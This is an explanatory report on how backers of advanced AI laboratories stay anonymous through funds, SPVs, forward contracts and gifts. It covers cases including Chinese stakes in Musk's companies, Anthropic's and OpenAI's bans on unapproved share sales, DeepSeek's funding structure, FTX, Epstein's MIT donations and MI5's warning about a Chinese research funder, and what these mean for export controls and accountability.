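# Anonymously financed advanced AI research: accountability and export-control risks

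## What counts as anonymously financed AI research?

Anonymously financed AI research is work on advanced artificial intelligence funded wholly or partly by people who conceal their identity from the public, the authorities or the laboratory itself. Most of this work is building and testing large AI models, which is expensive. A laboratory needs thousands of specialised chips and researchers who are in high demand, often for years before it has anything to sell. A few technology companies can fund this work from their profits. Other laboratories raise money from venture-capital firms, wealthy individuals, state investment funds, larger companies and charitable donors.

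Many backers stay anonymous for ordinary reasons. A rich person may want to avoid funding requests from other founders, and a company may not want competitors to learn what it is funding. Such privacy is lawful in most countries and common throughout private investment.

Anonymous funding of AI research is a public matter for two reasons. First, a funder may gain influence over a laboratory or see its technology, and outsiders cannot hold an unknown person accountable for how they use either. Second, governments ban or restrict dealings in advanced technology with particular companies and countries, and a laboratory can comply only if it knows who it is dealing with.

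### Hidden from whom?

"Anonymous" is an imprecise term because a backer can be unknown to the public but well known to the laboratory's chief executive. It helps to ask separately what the public, the regulator and the laboratory know about the backer. "Regulator" here means any government body with power over the investment. There are usually several, and a tax office, for example, may hold a name that export-control officials have never seen.

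The mildest case is an ordinary private funding round, in which a company not listed on a stock exchange sells new shares to investors it chooses. Discovery Loop, a laboratory founded in August 2026 by the former Google engineer Jeff Dean and three colleagues, held one that autumn. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion from investors that included the firms Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet. More than 200 individuals also invested, but he named only seven, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The announcement does not identify the other 190 or more, or state how much any investor contributed. None of this is irregular, because a private company in the United States does not have to publish its list of shareholders, and Discovery Loop disclosed more than it had to.

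Other arrangements hide more. The main combinations look like this:

| Arrangement | Public | Regulator | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private round | Knows some names | Can get the shareholder list from the company | Knows the shareholders on its own list |
| Confidential backer, with the laboratory's agreement | Does not know | Does not know unless it investigates | Knows |
| Backer who reports to a non-public government register | Does not know | Knows | Sees only an intermediate company |
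| Stake held through several layers of companies | Does not know | Does not know | Sees only an intermediate company |
| Named investor spending someone else's money | Knows a name | Knows a name | Knows a name, but not whose money it is |

These categories overlap in practice, partly because an agency may not know an investor's name but still be able to find it out. After an ordinary funding round, an agency with the power to demand documents could get the shareholder list within days. If a stake is held through layers of funds or companies, the laboratory has no list of the ultimate investors, so the agency must go to a fund manager or a company registry, quite possibly in a country that does not respond to such requests.

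Whether the laboratory knows who its backer is matters more than the everyday sense of "anonymous" suggests. The laboratory decides who sees its research, who sits on its board and who tours the building. If it knows its backer, it can check the name against the government's lists and keep that person away from controlled technology. It could also choose to help conceal the backer, which is a different problem. A laboratory that doesn't know may break the law without meaning to. Naming the backer publicly is neither necessary for this kind of check nor enough to ensure it, but it lets journalists, rivals and the laboratory's own staff notice what officials have missed.

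### The vocabulary of hidden ownership

A venture-capital firm mostly invests other people's money. It sets up and runs a fund, usually a limited partnership. The investors who supply the money are the fund's **limited partners**. They share in the profits but do not manage the fund or, as a rule, pick its investments. When a laboratory announces that a venture-capital firm has invested, the public therefore learns who manages the money but not who supplied it.

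A **special-purpose vehicle** (SPV) is a company or fund set up to hold one investment. Fifty people who each want a small stake in a laboratory can pool their money in an SPV, which then buys the shares. This is usually done so that the laboratory deals with one shareholder instead of fifty, but it also means that only the SPV appears on the laboratory's list of shareholders. An SPV can own another SPV, and the structure itself doesn't limit how many can be linked this way.

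A **nominee** is a person or company that holds shares in its own name on behalf of someone else, under a private agreement. Banks and brokers routinely do this for convenience. People also use nominees to hide who owns the shares, because the shareholder list shows only the nominee's name.

The **beneficial owner** of a company is the human being who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the paperwork names someone else, so a company can never be a beneficial owner. Laws that require companies to report their beneficial owners usually set a threshold, often 25% of the shares. Under a 25% threshold, if five people each own 20% of a company, none of them counts as a beneficial owner unless one controls it in some other way. **Look-through** means tracing a stake through every intermediate company or fund to the people behind it.

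**Source of funds** means where an investor's or donor's money came from, which is separate from ownership. Suppose a businessman with a real passport and a clean record buys $50 million of shares in a laboratory with money that a foreign company has quietly lent him. He will pass every identity check because he is who he claims to be. Only a check on the money, using records such as bank statements, loan agreements, or proof of the sale of a house or firm, would reveal the lender.

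Three kinds of law depend on these facts. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to certain countries, organisations and uses, so a seller has to know who the recipient is and sometimes who owns it. Investment screening lets a government review foreign stakes in sensitive companies and block them or attach conditions. Ownership register laws require companies to tell a government who their beneficial owners are, but only some governments open their registers to the public.

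### Why the question arises now

Until recently, the people who paid for ambitious AI research were fairly easy to name. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* recounts that this research used to happen in universities or inside corporations, as at Google's DeepMind, while start-ups looked for ways to make money from the results. Investors have now begun to fund the research itself through venture-backed labs, which Pete Sonsini, co-founder of the investment firm Laude Ventures, called "a new thing." People in the business call these start-ups neolabs, and they put long-term research and new models ahead of early profit. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million early in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, though its 25-year-old founder had no near-term plan to earn money and no idea for a product.

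The best-known count of neolabs comes from *The Economist*, which found that founders had set up 29 in two years and raised a combined $23 billion. Singh reported this finding in October 2026 in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Less than 35% of the neolabs, or at most ten, had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published any code. According to the same article, Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. If the count includes that company, it raised about a third of the total.

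Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* gives higher figures of more than 40 laboratories and $40 billion over three years. Radical invests in such companies and co-led the Discovery Loop round, so it has an interest in making the wave look large. The longer period, and perhaps a looser definition, also explain some of the difference. Both sums are small compared with the $222 billion that, according to Mint, American AI start-ups of all kinds raised in 2025 alone. The counts establish that a new class of privately funded laboratory exists, but they don't show what share of the money came from investors whose names are hidden, or that the money is suspect.

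Dependence on investors still matters. A company with customers can turn down an awkward investor and live on its sales for a while, and outsiders can examine its products. A laboratory with no revenue depends entirely on its investors, and the public may know little about it beyond the founders' names and a valuation. Safe Superintelligence is again an extreme example. It had no product when it raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation. Even its investors had received only limited insight into the research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The names of its larger backers were public. Greenoaks led the round with $500 million, and Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, Google and Nvidia also took part.

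That last case should ease the worry somewhat, because a shareholder who learns almost nothing about the research, whether anonymous or named, has little to pass on. The most sought-after laboratories can also choose their investors, since they have more offers than they need (Dean called his round oversubscribed). But the scarcity of shares also leads people who cannot buy them directly to look for someone who will sell them a stake in a vehicle that can.

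Not every leading developer will stay private. In November 2026, Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was about to raise about $90 billion in a stock-market listing, while OpenAI remained unlisted at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A listed company in the United States must publish audited accounts, and anyone who acquires more than 5% of its voting shares must generally disclose it. Most neolabs won't face these requirements for years, if ever.

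### Partly concealed, so far

No frontier laboratory, meaning one that works on the most capable models, is publicly known to run wholly on anonymous money. The documented cases are more limited and involve minority stakes held through investment vehicles, anonymous gifts, and buyers of computing power who stood behind other companies. The lack of a known case is some evidence that no wholly anonymous laboratory exists, because an organisation that spends billions on chips, electricity and staff is hard to keep secret. It is weaker evidence against further anonymous backers, because a well-hidden 3% stake would leave no public trace.

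The closest thing to a newer case involves a hidden developer. In August 2026, a coding model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that the model was free and that its unnamed provider kept every prompt users sent. A day later, Riley (2026), in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, could not identify the builder either. The developer's anonymity does not show that anyone concealed the funding. Established companies sometimes test a model under a cover name before launch, as OpenAI did on OpenRouter in 2025 with an early version of GPT-4.1, so a laboratory with well-known shareholders could have built Ox Alpha.

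### The example lab

An invented company, **the example lab**, makes it easier to see what each law would cover, because the real cases are partial and their details are often disputed. The lab is a private US company with no revenue, and investors have just valued it at $20 billion after a funding round. V, an SPV, holds 4.5% of the lab, worth $900 million. V is registered in the Cayman Islands, a British territory where many investment funds have their legal home. A foreign fund, F, owns 70% of V, and a company, L, owns 60% of F.

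L is on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces most export controls, keeps this list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled American items without a licence. The chain of ownership therefore runs:

L → 60% of F → 70% of V → 4.5% of the example lab

L's stake can be measured by economic interest or by control, and the two give different figures. Multiplying the shares gives L's economic interest in the lab, which is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.045 = 0.0189, or 1.89%, worth $378 million. L's economic interest in V is 42%, which is less than half. But if votes go with ownership, L can direct F, F can direct V, and L therefore controls the whole 4.5% of the lab that V holds. Votes in a fund often do not go with ownership. If L is only a limited partner in F, the fund's manager makes the decisions, and L has a claim on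 most of the fund's profits but little say in what it does.

Only V from this ownership chain appears on the lab's list of shareholders. If the lab asks V who its majority owner is and gets a truthful answer, it learns about F. It then has to ask who owns F to learn about L. Even then it will not have found a beneficial owner, because L is a company and the people who own L are still unknown.

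## How do investors in AI companies stay hidden?

Venture-capital firms, wealth managers and brokers routinely set up funds and vehicles like F and V in the example, mostly for clients who have nothing to hide. An investor can stay hidden behind them without anyone forging a document or breaking a law. Lawsuits, press reports and AI companies' own notices describe cases in which an investor's name or the origin of the money stayed hidden. Nobody has established that any technology reached a backer through these funds or vehicles.

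### From the investor to the shareholder register

Suppose a wealthy woman wants to invest in a private AI laboratory that does not accept individual investors. Her simplest option is a venture-capital fund. She signs an agreement with the fund's manager, contributes money and becomes a limited partner. The manager and the fund's administrator, an outside firm that keeps its books, both know her name. The laboratory deals with the manager and has no list of the limited partners. It can ask for one, but managers often promise their investors confidentiality.

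US law requires fund managers to find out relatively little about their investors. Securities rules generally require a manager to have good reason to think that an investor is rich enough to take the risk, but this test doesn't cover the investor's nationality or employer. Sanctions law forbids managers to deal with anyone on the government's sanctions lists, so in practice they check investors' names against those lists. Banks and brokers have long had to verify who their customers are. In 2024 the US Treasury issued a rule to extend anti-money-laundering duties to many investment advisers, the firms that manage funds, but it then postponed the start to January 2028. The Cayman Islands already require funds based there to identify their investors, but the names are kept in the administrator's files and don't appear in any public register.

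A **feeder fund** collects money from one group of clients, such as the customers of a single wealth manager, and passes all of it to a larger fund. The larger fund then has one limited partner instead of perhaps eighty. If the same firm runs both funds, it still knows every client's name. If a wealth manager in another country runs the feeder, the larger fund's manager often accepts the wealth manager's written assurance that he has checked his clients. The quality of those checks then depends on the wealth manager and the authorities in his country.

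The larger fund may then join other investors in an SPV. The laboratory knows the SPV, whose organiser knows the fund. An American SPV that raises money privately normally files a short public form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator. The form lists the SPV's name, the people who run it, the amount raised and the number of investors, but not who the investors are. Many SPVs have claimed to offer access to Anthropic, and some of them are on file with the SEC, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026).

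The SPV still has to acquire shares. It can buy new ones in a funding round, where the laboratory has at least chosen to sell to it. Otherwise it buys from an existing shareholder, often an employee who wants cash. Axios notes that most start-ups require board approval for resales of common stock, the kind employees usually hold. Many also keep a right to buy the shares before an outsider can. The company sees the buyer's name when a resale goes through this process, but some deals bypass it. In a **forward contract**, the existing shareholder keeps the shares and promises to deliver them, or their value, later. The share register does not change, and the company may never hear of the deal.

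| Step | What the laboratory sees | Who knows the investor's name | Who has a legal duty to ask, and about what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | The fund and its manager | The manager and the administrator | The manager, about her wealth and the sanctions lists |
| Feeder fund, run by someone else | The larger fund | The feeder's manager and administrator | The feeder's manager, under the law where the feeder is based |
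| SPV | The SPV and its organiser | Still only the people at the feeder | The organiser, about the SPV's direct investors |
| Approved resale | The buyer, here the SPV | Still only the people at the feeder | A broker, if there is one, about its own customers |
| Forward contract | Only the existing shareholder | Still only the people at the feeder | A broker, if there is one, about its own customers |

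When a separate feeder is involved, only the feeder learns the woman's name. Everyone closer to the laboratory knows only the next company up. No general US rule requires the laboratory to find out who is behind the investor named on its register, so it has to decide for itself to ask. If it doesn't, it may break sanctions or export-control law.

People have good reasons to build such chains anyway. An SPV spares the company from collecting hundreds of signatures whenever shareholders have to agree to something. It can also help the company avoid public reporting, which a US company with more than $10 million in assets must generally begin once it has 2,000 shareholders on its register, because an SPV normally counts as one shareholder. SPVs also give small investors access to successful start-ups, which now stay private for longer. Fortune (2025) described how companies including the share-trading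 app Robinhood and Forge, a marketplace for private shares, have tried to create vehicles for ordinary customers, with the drawback that private companies disclose little. Some people also don't want their neighbours to know what they own. Only this last purpose requires keeping names from the laboratory. An organiser could give the laboratory a list of investors in confidence, and the laboratory could make that a condition of the sale.

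### Who could work out the example lab's hidden owner?

L's economic interest in the example lab is 1.89% (0.60 × 0.70 × 4.5%), or $378 million, but it does not appear on the lab's register. The lab knows that V holds 4.5% of its shares, V's organiser knows that F supplied 70% of V's money, and F's manager knows that L supplied 60% of F's. None of them can calculate L's interest without the others' figures, and V's organiser may not know that L exists.

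Of V's $900 million, $630 million came through F, and $378 million of that is L's. The other $522 million in V belongs to investors who may be unremarkable and may not know about L either. Even if V's organiser names F when the lab asks, F's manager may refuse to name his investors because he has promised them confidentiality, and the lab has no contract with F that would let it insist.

A forward contract would hide L even better. If V had signed one with a founder of the lab for the same 4.5%, instead of buying shares, the register would still show the founder and V would not appear. L's exposure to the lab's value would still be $378 million. However, V would have no standing as a shareholder, and if the founder broke the agreement, V could pursue only the founder.

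L could also hold several stakes of this size through unrelated vehicles, and nobody at the lab would be able to add them up.

### Chinese clients in xAI, SpaceX and Neuralink

In the best-documented chain of this kind, wealthy people in China invested through asset managers in three companies controlled by Elon Musk: the AI developer xAI, the rocket maker SpaceX and the brain-implant company Neuralink. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2025 that three Chinese-backed asset managers had sold their clients more than $30 million of shares in these companies over two years, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Herald's *Chinese investors privately take stakes in Elon Musk's companies* (2025).

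*Chinese investors privately take stakes in Elon Musk's companies* (2025), StockNews24's reproduction of the newspaper's text, describes how the asset managers pooled their clients' money in a Cayman Islands company. That company invested in American funds run by Western private-equity firms, which already held shares in Musk's businesses. Pooling kept the Chinese money out of public records of the holdings, and the asset managers used this as a selling point, telling clients that they had designed the vehicles to avoid disclosure.

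One of the managers, Homaer Financial, asked its American partners whether they accepted Chinese money, a person close to Homaer told the *Financial Times*. If so, those partners would have known that the money was Chinese, though not necessarily who the clients were. It is unclear whether Musk's companies also knew, because none of them answered the newspaper's questions.

An earlier deal suggests that publicity was the main obstacle. In 2021 Leo Group, a Chinese company, announced that it would invest $50 million in SpaceX through Tomales Bay Capital, a Californian investment firm. The firm cancelled the deal less than a week later, citing SpaceX's discomfort with public disclosure of the Chinese stake, according to the lawsuit that followed. ProPublica reported that a witness in the dispute testified that such investors would typically "set up BVI [British Virgin Islands] structures or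 Cayman structures or Hong Kong structures". Experts told ProPublica they were troubled that a defence contractor might actively conceal foreign owners.

The $30 million, which covers three companies with no separate figure for xAI, is small compared with the more than $10 billion that SpaceX alone had raised since 2002. The figure includes only three asset managers who spoke to a reporter, so the real total is probably higher. There is a little more evidence for SpaceX, including an investor ledger that ProPublica later obtained. In an earlier article republished by Asia Times, ProPublica found that the few Chinese stakes with a publicly known value came to well under $100 million.

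People involved in the transactions told the *Financial Times* that the investors mainly wanted profit and that the money had little to do with technology transfer or influence on policy. They had an interest in saying so, but the terms of the deals give their account some independent support. Investors received little or no information about the companies' finances, and the American partner usually had to sell the stake in an extreme event such as a military conflict. An investor who cannot see a company's accounts is unlikely to see its model's code through the same stake. Nusca (2025), in *We haven’t seen a VC investment boom like this in years*, also pointed out that SPVs are legal, and was concerned instead about Musk's business ties to China while he was working for the US government.

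SpaceX, which by then had an AI business, was stricter when it listed on the stock market in June 2026, barring investors in mainland China and Hong Kong from the offering. The South China Morning Post found would-be buyers turning to offshore accounts and to Chinese shares that might rise along with SpaceX. OpenAI is likely to impose the same restriction when it lists, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (2026). Such a rule stops a person in Shanghai who applies under his own name, but it would probably miss him if he applied through a Cayman vehicle shared with forty others.

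### Resales that Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to recognise

Demand for shares in the leading laboratories has created a busy trade in indirect stakes. More than a dozen founders and investors told Business Insider that they were overwhelmed by unsolicited offers to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), according to Futurism. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by declaring such sales void.

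In July 2025, OpenAI published a notice that nobody may transfer its shares, directly or indirectly, without its written consent (OpenAI, 2025). The notice lists the usual ways around this rule: unauthorised share sales, SPVs, forward contracts, and digital tokens that represent shares or a stake in an SPV. OpenAI also warns that these transactions may invalidate the underlying shares. This warning matters most to employees and early investors who are thinking of selling, since they could lose shares they acquired legitimately.

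Anthropic (2026) went further in a notice first published in February 2026. Any transfer of its stock without board approval is void, and the buyer does not become a stockholder. Anthropic does not permit SPVs to acquire its shares, even in funding rounds, and advises the public to assume that any indirect offer is invalid. The notice drew attention in May, when it named eight trading platforms. Two of them, Hiive and Forge, told Axios that they only arrange transfers that the issuing company has approved, and Forge asked Anthropic to remove it from the list. By October the list had shrunk to one firm, Unicorns Exchange. Anthropic says that removing a firm does not mean it approves the firm's products.

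The ban is hard to enforce. Some SPVs sign an agreement with an authorised holder instead of trying to buy shares, and companies can hardly detect these agreements, according to Axios. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, a restriction introduced after someone acquired shares binds that holder only with the holder's consent. Axios expected little enforcement anyway, because a legal fight over small investors could delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. An opinion article in RealClearMarkets, *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?*, argued that some of the SPVs had only ever been disguised bets on Anthropic's valuation.

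Someone whose purchase is void, or who holds only a private bet on Anthropic's price, has no vote and no right to information from the company. The ban therefore limits a hidden buyer's influence if Anthropic applies it, but it does much less to reveal who the buyer is. It may even push some buyers out of SPVs, which leave a filing with the SEC, and into private contracts that leave no public record. Both companies' notices present the problem as one of invalid transfers and possible fraud, and neither mentions foreign investors or export controls.

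### A founder-run vehicle at DeepSeek

The investment vehicle used by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, seems to protect the founder's control more than anyone's privacy. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed the laboratory through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, until it first took outside money in June 2026. The Information reported that investors had to put their capital into a limited partnership managed by Liang, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a Chinese state fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek and can vote and sell its stake. Reuters could not immediately verify this account, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

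A secondary account, ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, puts the round at about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang supplied 20 billion himself, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. By this account, the state fund contributed roughly 1 billion, about 3% of the outside money, and received the only outside vote.

A look-through calculation that counts only money would rank Tencent as the most important outside backer, because it invested ten times as much as the state fund, although Tencent has no say in how DeepSeek runs. Money and control also need to be distinguished in Liang's own stake. Before the round, he held 34% of DeepSeek directly and controlled the partnership that owned the other 66%, according to registry data cited by ciw.news. The article gives his combined control as about 84%, but that looks more like his economic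 interest, because a person who votes 34% of the shares and directs the holder of the rest controls all of them.

The main investors in DeepSeek are not anonymous. Liang knows who they are because he runs the partnership through which they invested, and reporters soon learned the largest names. But DeepSeek's shareholder register presumably lists the partnership rather than Tencent and CATL. A second round in October 2026 raised about 100 billion yuan, roughly twice as much as the first, with CATL and Tencent among the biggest investors, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also took part.

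### FTX and the hidden source of funds

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, then one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, backed Anthropic openly. In 2022 Anthropic publicly named him as the lead investor in a $580 million funding round, and about $500 million of that came from his group of companies. FTX collapsed that November. A year later a New York jury convicted him of fraud, after prosecutors showed that he had taken customers' deposits and spent them on venture investments, among other things.

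Tracing FTX's investment in Anthropic to its beneficial owner would have led only to Sam Bankman-Fried, whom Anthropic already knew. The money belonged to FTX's customers, who did not know they might be financing an AI laboratory.

FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer, at roughly $500 million, was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The public knows this because the sale needed a bankruptcy judge's approval and the administrators had to file the buyers' names with the court. If FTX had stayed solvent and sold the shares privately, US law would not have required anyone to publish the buyers' names.

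## What if the hidden money is a gift or a grant?

An investigator can trace a shareholder, even through F and V in the example, but a donor may leave much less evidence. If L secretly paid for a research post at a university's AI laboratory, it would own no part of the laboratory, and the university's accounts would show only a payment from the foundation L used.

Ownership registers and most investment screening miss gifts and grants because the donor acquires no stake. Export controls still apply if the donor receives controlled technology, but a laboratory does not have to report a gift to an export-control agency.

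A donor gets no formal return for a gift but may choose which professor or subject it supports. A grant usually pays for a described project, and the recipient reports on the results. Either can bring access and influence that a passive investor may never get. L, a limited partner several layers away, might never visit the example lab, while someone who gives a professor $100,000 may tour it, meet the researchers, boast of the connection and help decide what they study.

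### Jeffrey Epstein and the MIT Media Lab

The fullest public account of anonymous gifts to AI researchers comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After the press revealed in 2019 that MIT had accepted money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, its governing board hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) draws on interviews with 59 people and more than 610,000 emails and other documents, but the investigators had limited access to deleted emails, text messages and accounts outside MIT.

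Epstein made ten donations to MIT between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000. The first, of $100,000, supported Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research. The other nine, worth $750,000, came after Epstein's conviction in 2008. The Media Lab received $525,000 of this, and the physicist and engineer Seth Lloyd received $225,000. The Media Lab's share included $300,000 for the work of Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Epstein had introduced to its director, Joi Ito. Support for Minsky and Bach made up almost half of the ten donations' value. These were small sums for a university that received more than $600 million in donations in its 2019 financial year, but they mattered to individual researchers. The Media Lab hired Bach largely because Epstein subsidised the cost.

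In 2012 Epstein and Lloyd tried to keep MIT from vetting Epstein as a donor, and the vetting failed even though MIT had his name almost from the start. Other universities had refused Epstein's money since his conviction, and he told Lloyd he would send two payments of $50,000 "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd gave MIT's staff only the name of Epstein's assistant. The assistant identified Epstein a week later, but the fundraising officer who had asked her knew nothing of his past. MIT's donor researchers found his criminal record by November and noted it in a database. Nobody told the university's leaders, and the second $50,000 arrived in December.

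Senior officials did learn of the next gift, $100,000 for Ito to spend as he wished. Jeffrey Newton, the vice president for fundraising, at first meant to return it. According to Newton, Ito then suggested ways to conceal the origin of Epstein's money, including swapping donations with someone else's foundation. In June 2013, Newton, the general counsel Gregory Morgan and the treasurer Israel Ruiz agreed on a compromise. MIT would keep the money and accept more, provided that the gifts were small, unrestricted and recorded as anonymous, and that Epstein did not publicise them. They wanted to protect MIT's reputation and stop Epstein from using MIT to repair his own. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could recall MIT imposing anonymity on any other donor who had not asked for it.

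Epstein ignored the condition. His websites advertised his support for MIT, and his foundation issued press releases about two MIT projects he had not funded. When a Reuters reporter asked about the relationship in January 2015, the Media Lab denied the false claims without mentioning the real gifts. Epstein still got some of the prestige, and the secrecy kept outsiders from learning what he had paid for.

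Epstein also got access, visiting the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 without the central administration's knowledge. He put $1.25 million into two of Ito's private ventures, more than he ever gave MIT. One of them was set up to commercialise technology developed at MIT. His influence over the research is harder to establish. He and Ito discussed a centre for the study of deception in evolution, and Epstein wrote to him about "dollars control staff", but he never funded the centre. Bach's post is the clearest case in which Epstein's money affected what the Media Lab did.

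Media Lab staff who knew the donor's name had warned Ito as early as March 2013. Braceras and colleagues concluded that the three officials had acted in good faith and broken no law or university policy, partly because MIT had no policy on controversial donors. They also concluded that the officials had made "collective and significant errors in judgment" and that MIT's president had not known of the gifts. Ito resigned in 2019, and MIT placed Lloyd on paid leave after the report, according to MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020). Both men have apologised.

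Two larger anonymous gifts remain in dispute. Epstein claimed to have arranged $2 million for the Media Lab from Bill Gates and $5 million from the financier Leon Black. The lawyers found no evidence that either man had passed on Epstein's money, so the investigation does not support the suggestion in Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) that Ito's idea of a swap "seems to have worked". Gates denied that Epstein had anything to do with his gift. Black had acknowledged giving to charities affiliated with Epstein, but had not addressed whether he gave to MIT at Epstein's request.

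### MI5's alert about a Chinese research funder

Some British academics may have worked on projects without knowing who was paying for them. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, issued a public warning about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) in Beijing. MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*. MI5 assessed that the institute exists mainly to fund academic research that makes the ministry better at spying. More than 100 academics with links to Britain had contributed to its projects, on subjects that included AI, cybersecurity and covert communications. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Britain called the allegations "baseless".

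According to MI5, the ministry gave money to the institute, which passed it to a research project in China that British academics joined. An academic could know and trust her Chinese co-author without hearing of either funder. Infosecurity Magazine's *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* quotes MI5 as acknowledging that some contributors may not have known of the institute's role. MI5 also said that many had acted in good faith, because the institute's links to the ministry were unclear.

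The alert makes ignorance a weaker defence. Under section 3 of Britain's National Security Act 2023, it is a crime to do something likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service in its UK-related activities, if the person knows or reasonably ought to know this. A separate offence covers obtaining a material benefit from such a service. The law firm Kingsley Napley argues in *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026) that universities and researchers can no longer claim to be unaware of the connection. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to the heads of all UK universities about ending their relationships with the institute.

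MI5 told universities to trace the money behind any joint research with Chinese institutions, but many may be unable to do so. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that the ultimate source of a foreign partner's funding is very hard to find. A 2023 law provides for England's university regulator to monitor overseas funding for threats to free speech rather than espionage, but that provision was not in force when MI5 issued its alert.

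CGTRI funded a project involving four founders of Z.ai, a leading Chinese AI company also known as Zhipu. It ran from January 2018 to December 2021 with an approved budget of 2.94 million yuan, a little over $400,000. *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Straits Times, describes tools for analysing social-media posts, detecting important events and mapping people's connections. The researchers also wanted to build a knowledge base of "China-related key persons", a group they did not define. Li Juanzi, a Z.ai co-founder and Tsinghua University professor, led the project with a CGTRI engineer and a Southeast University professor. Three other founders, including chief executive Zhang Peng, contributed papers, patents or software.

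James Mulvenon, an intelligence analyst at the contractor Pamir Consulting, told Bloomberg that the ministry had "an obvious interest" in funding such work. But nobody has shown that the founders knew of any link to Chinese intelligence, and MI5's alert did not mention Z.ai. The four founders and the company did not respond to Bloomberg. The money supported an academic project that began before Z.ai existed, and a state science foundation paid part of the project's budget, so CGTRI's funding does not make it a backer of the company.

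The researchers openly named CGTRI as a funder of this project in a 78-page report on a Chinese government website. If MI5 is right, the hidden party was the ministry behind CGTRI. Z.ai has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, and its financial reports name the founders as shareholders. But a search for the company's owners would not turn up a grant that supported the founders' earlier research.

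### An anonymous cryptocurrency gift

In 2021 a donor unknown to the public gave 3,001 units of a cryptocurrency called MKR to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, about twice its next-largest grant, which was roughly $7.7 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes the donor only as a long-time supporter and cryptocurrency investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017.

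The gift's only published condition was a spending limit. MIRI could use at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. This gave MIRI several years of predictable income, and the published terms included no instructions about research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the donor influenced the research informally, but no public evidence suggests it.

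MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, alongside $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It does not indicate whether the anonymous donor is the same person as in 2021. When MIRI estimated how many people had supported the fundraiser, it counted all anonymous donors as one to simplify its records.

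A charity of this kind must normally report the names of its largest donors to the US tax authorities, which keep them confidential. But someone can give through a **donor-advised fund**, an account at another charity, which makes donations on the account holder's advice. The recipient may then know only the name of that charity, much as a laboratory may know only the name of an SPV.

### Why donors want anonymity

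Like investors, many donors stay anonymous to avoid requests for money. Others think charity should not bring the giver any credit, a view with a long religious history. A donor may also want to support an unpopular cause without putting their job or family at risk. People who hold cryptocurrency have a particular reason to avoid publicity, because a robber can force them to transfer a fortune on the spot and the payment is hard to reverse.

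American courts take some of these fears seriously. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, after members had been threatened and lost jobs. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The majority found that California was collecting far more names than it needed to investigate fraud, and that the rule could deter people from giving.

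Critics object that secrecy also hides conflicts of interest. If an AI company's owner secretly funded a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, readers of its work would have no reason to discount a favourable verdict. Colleagues, students and other donors also lose the chance to object. Some people who advised Ito argued that society is better off when money from bad sources goes to good uses. Even if that is right, it supports accepting the money but not concealing its source.

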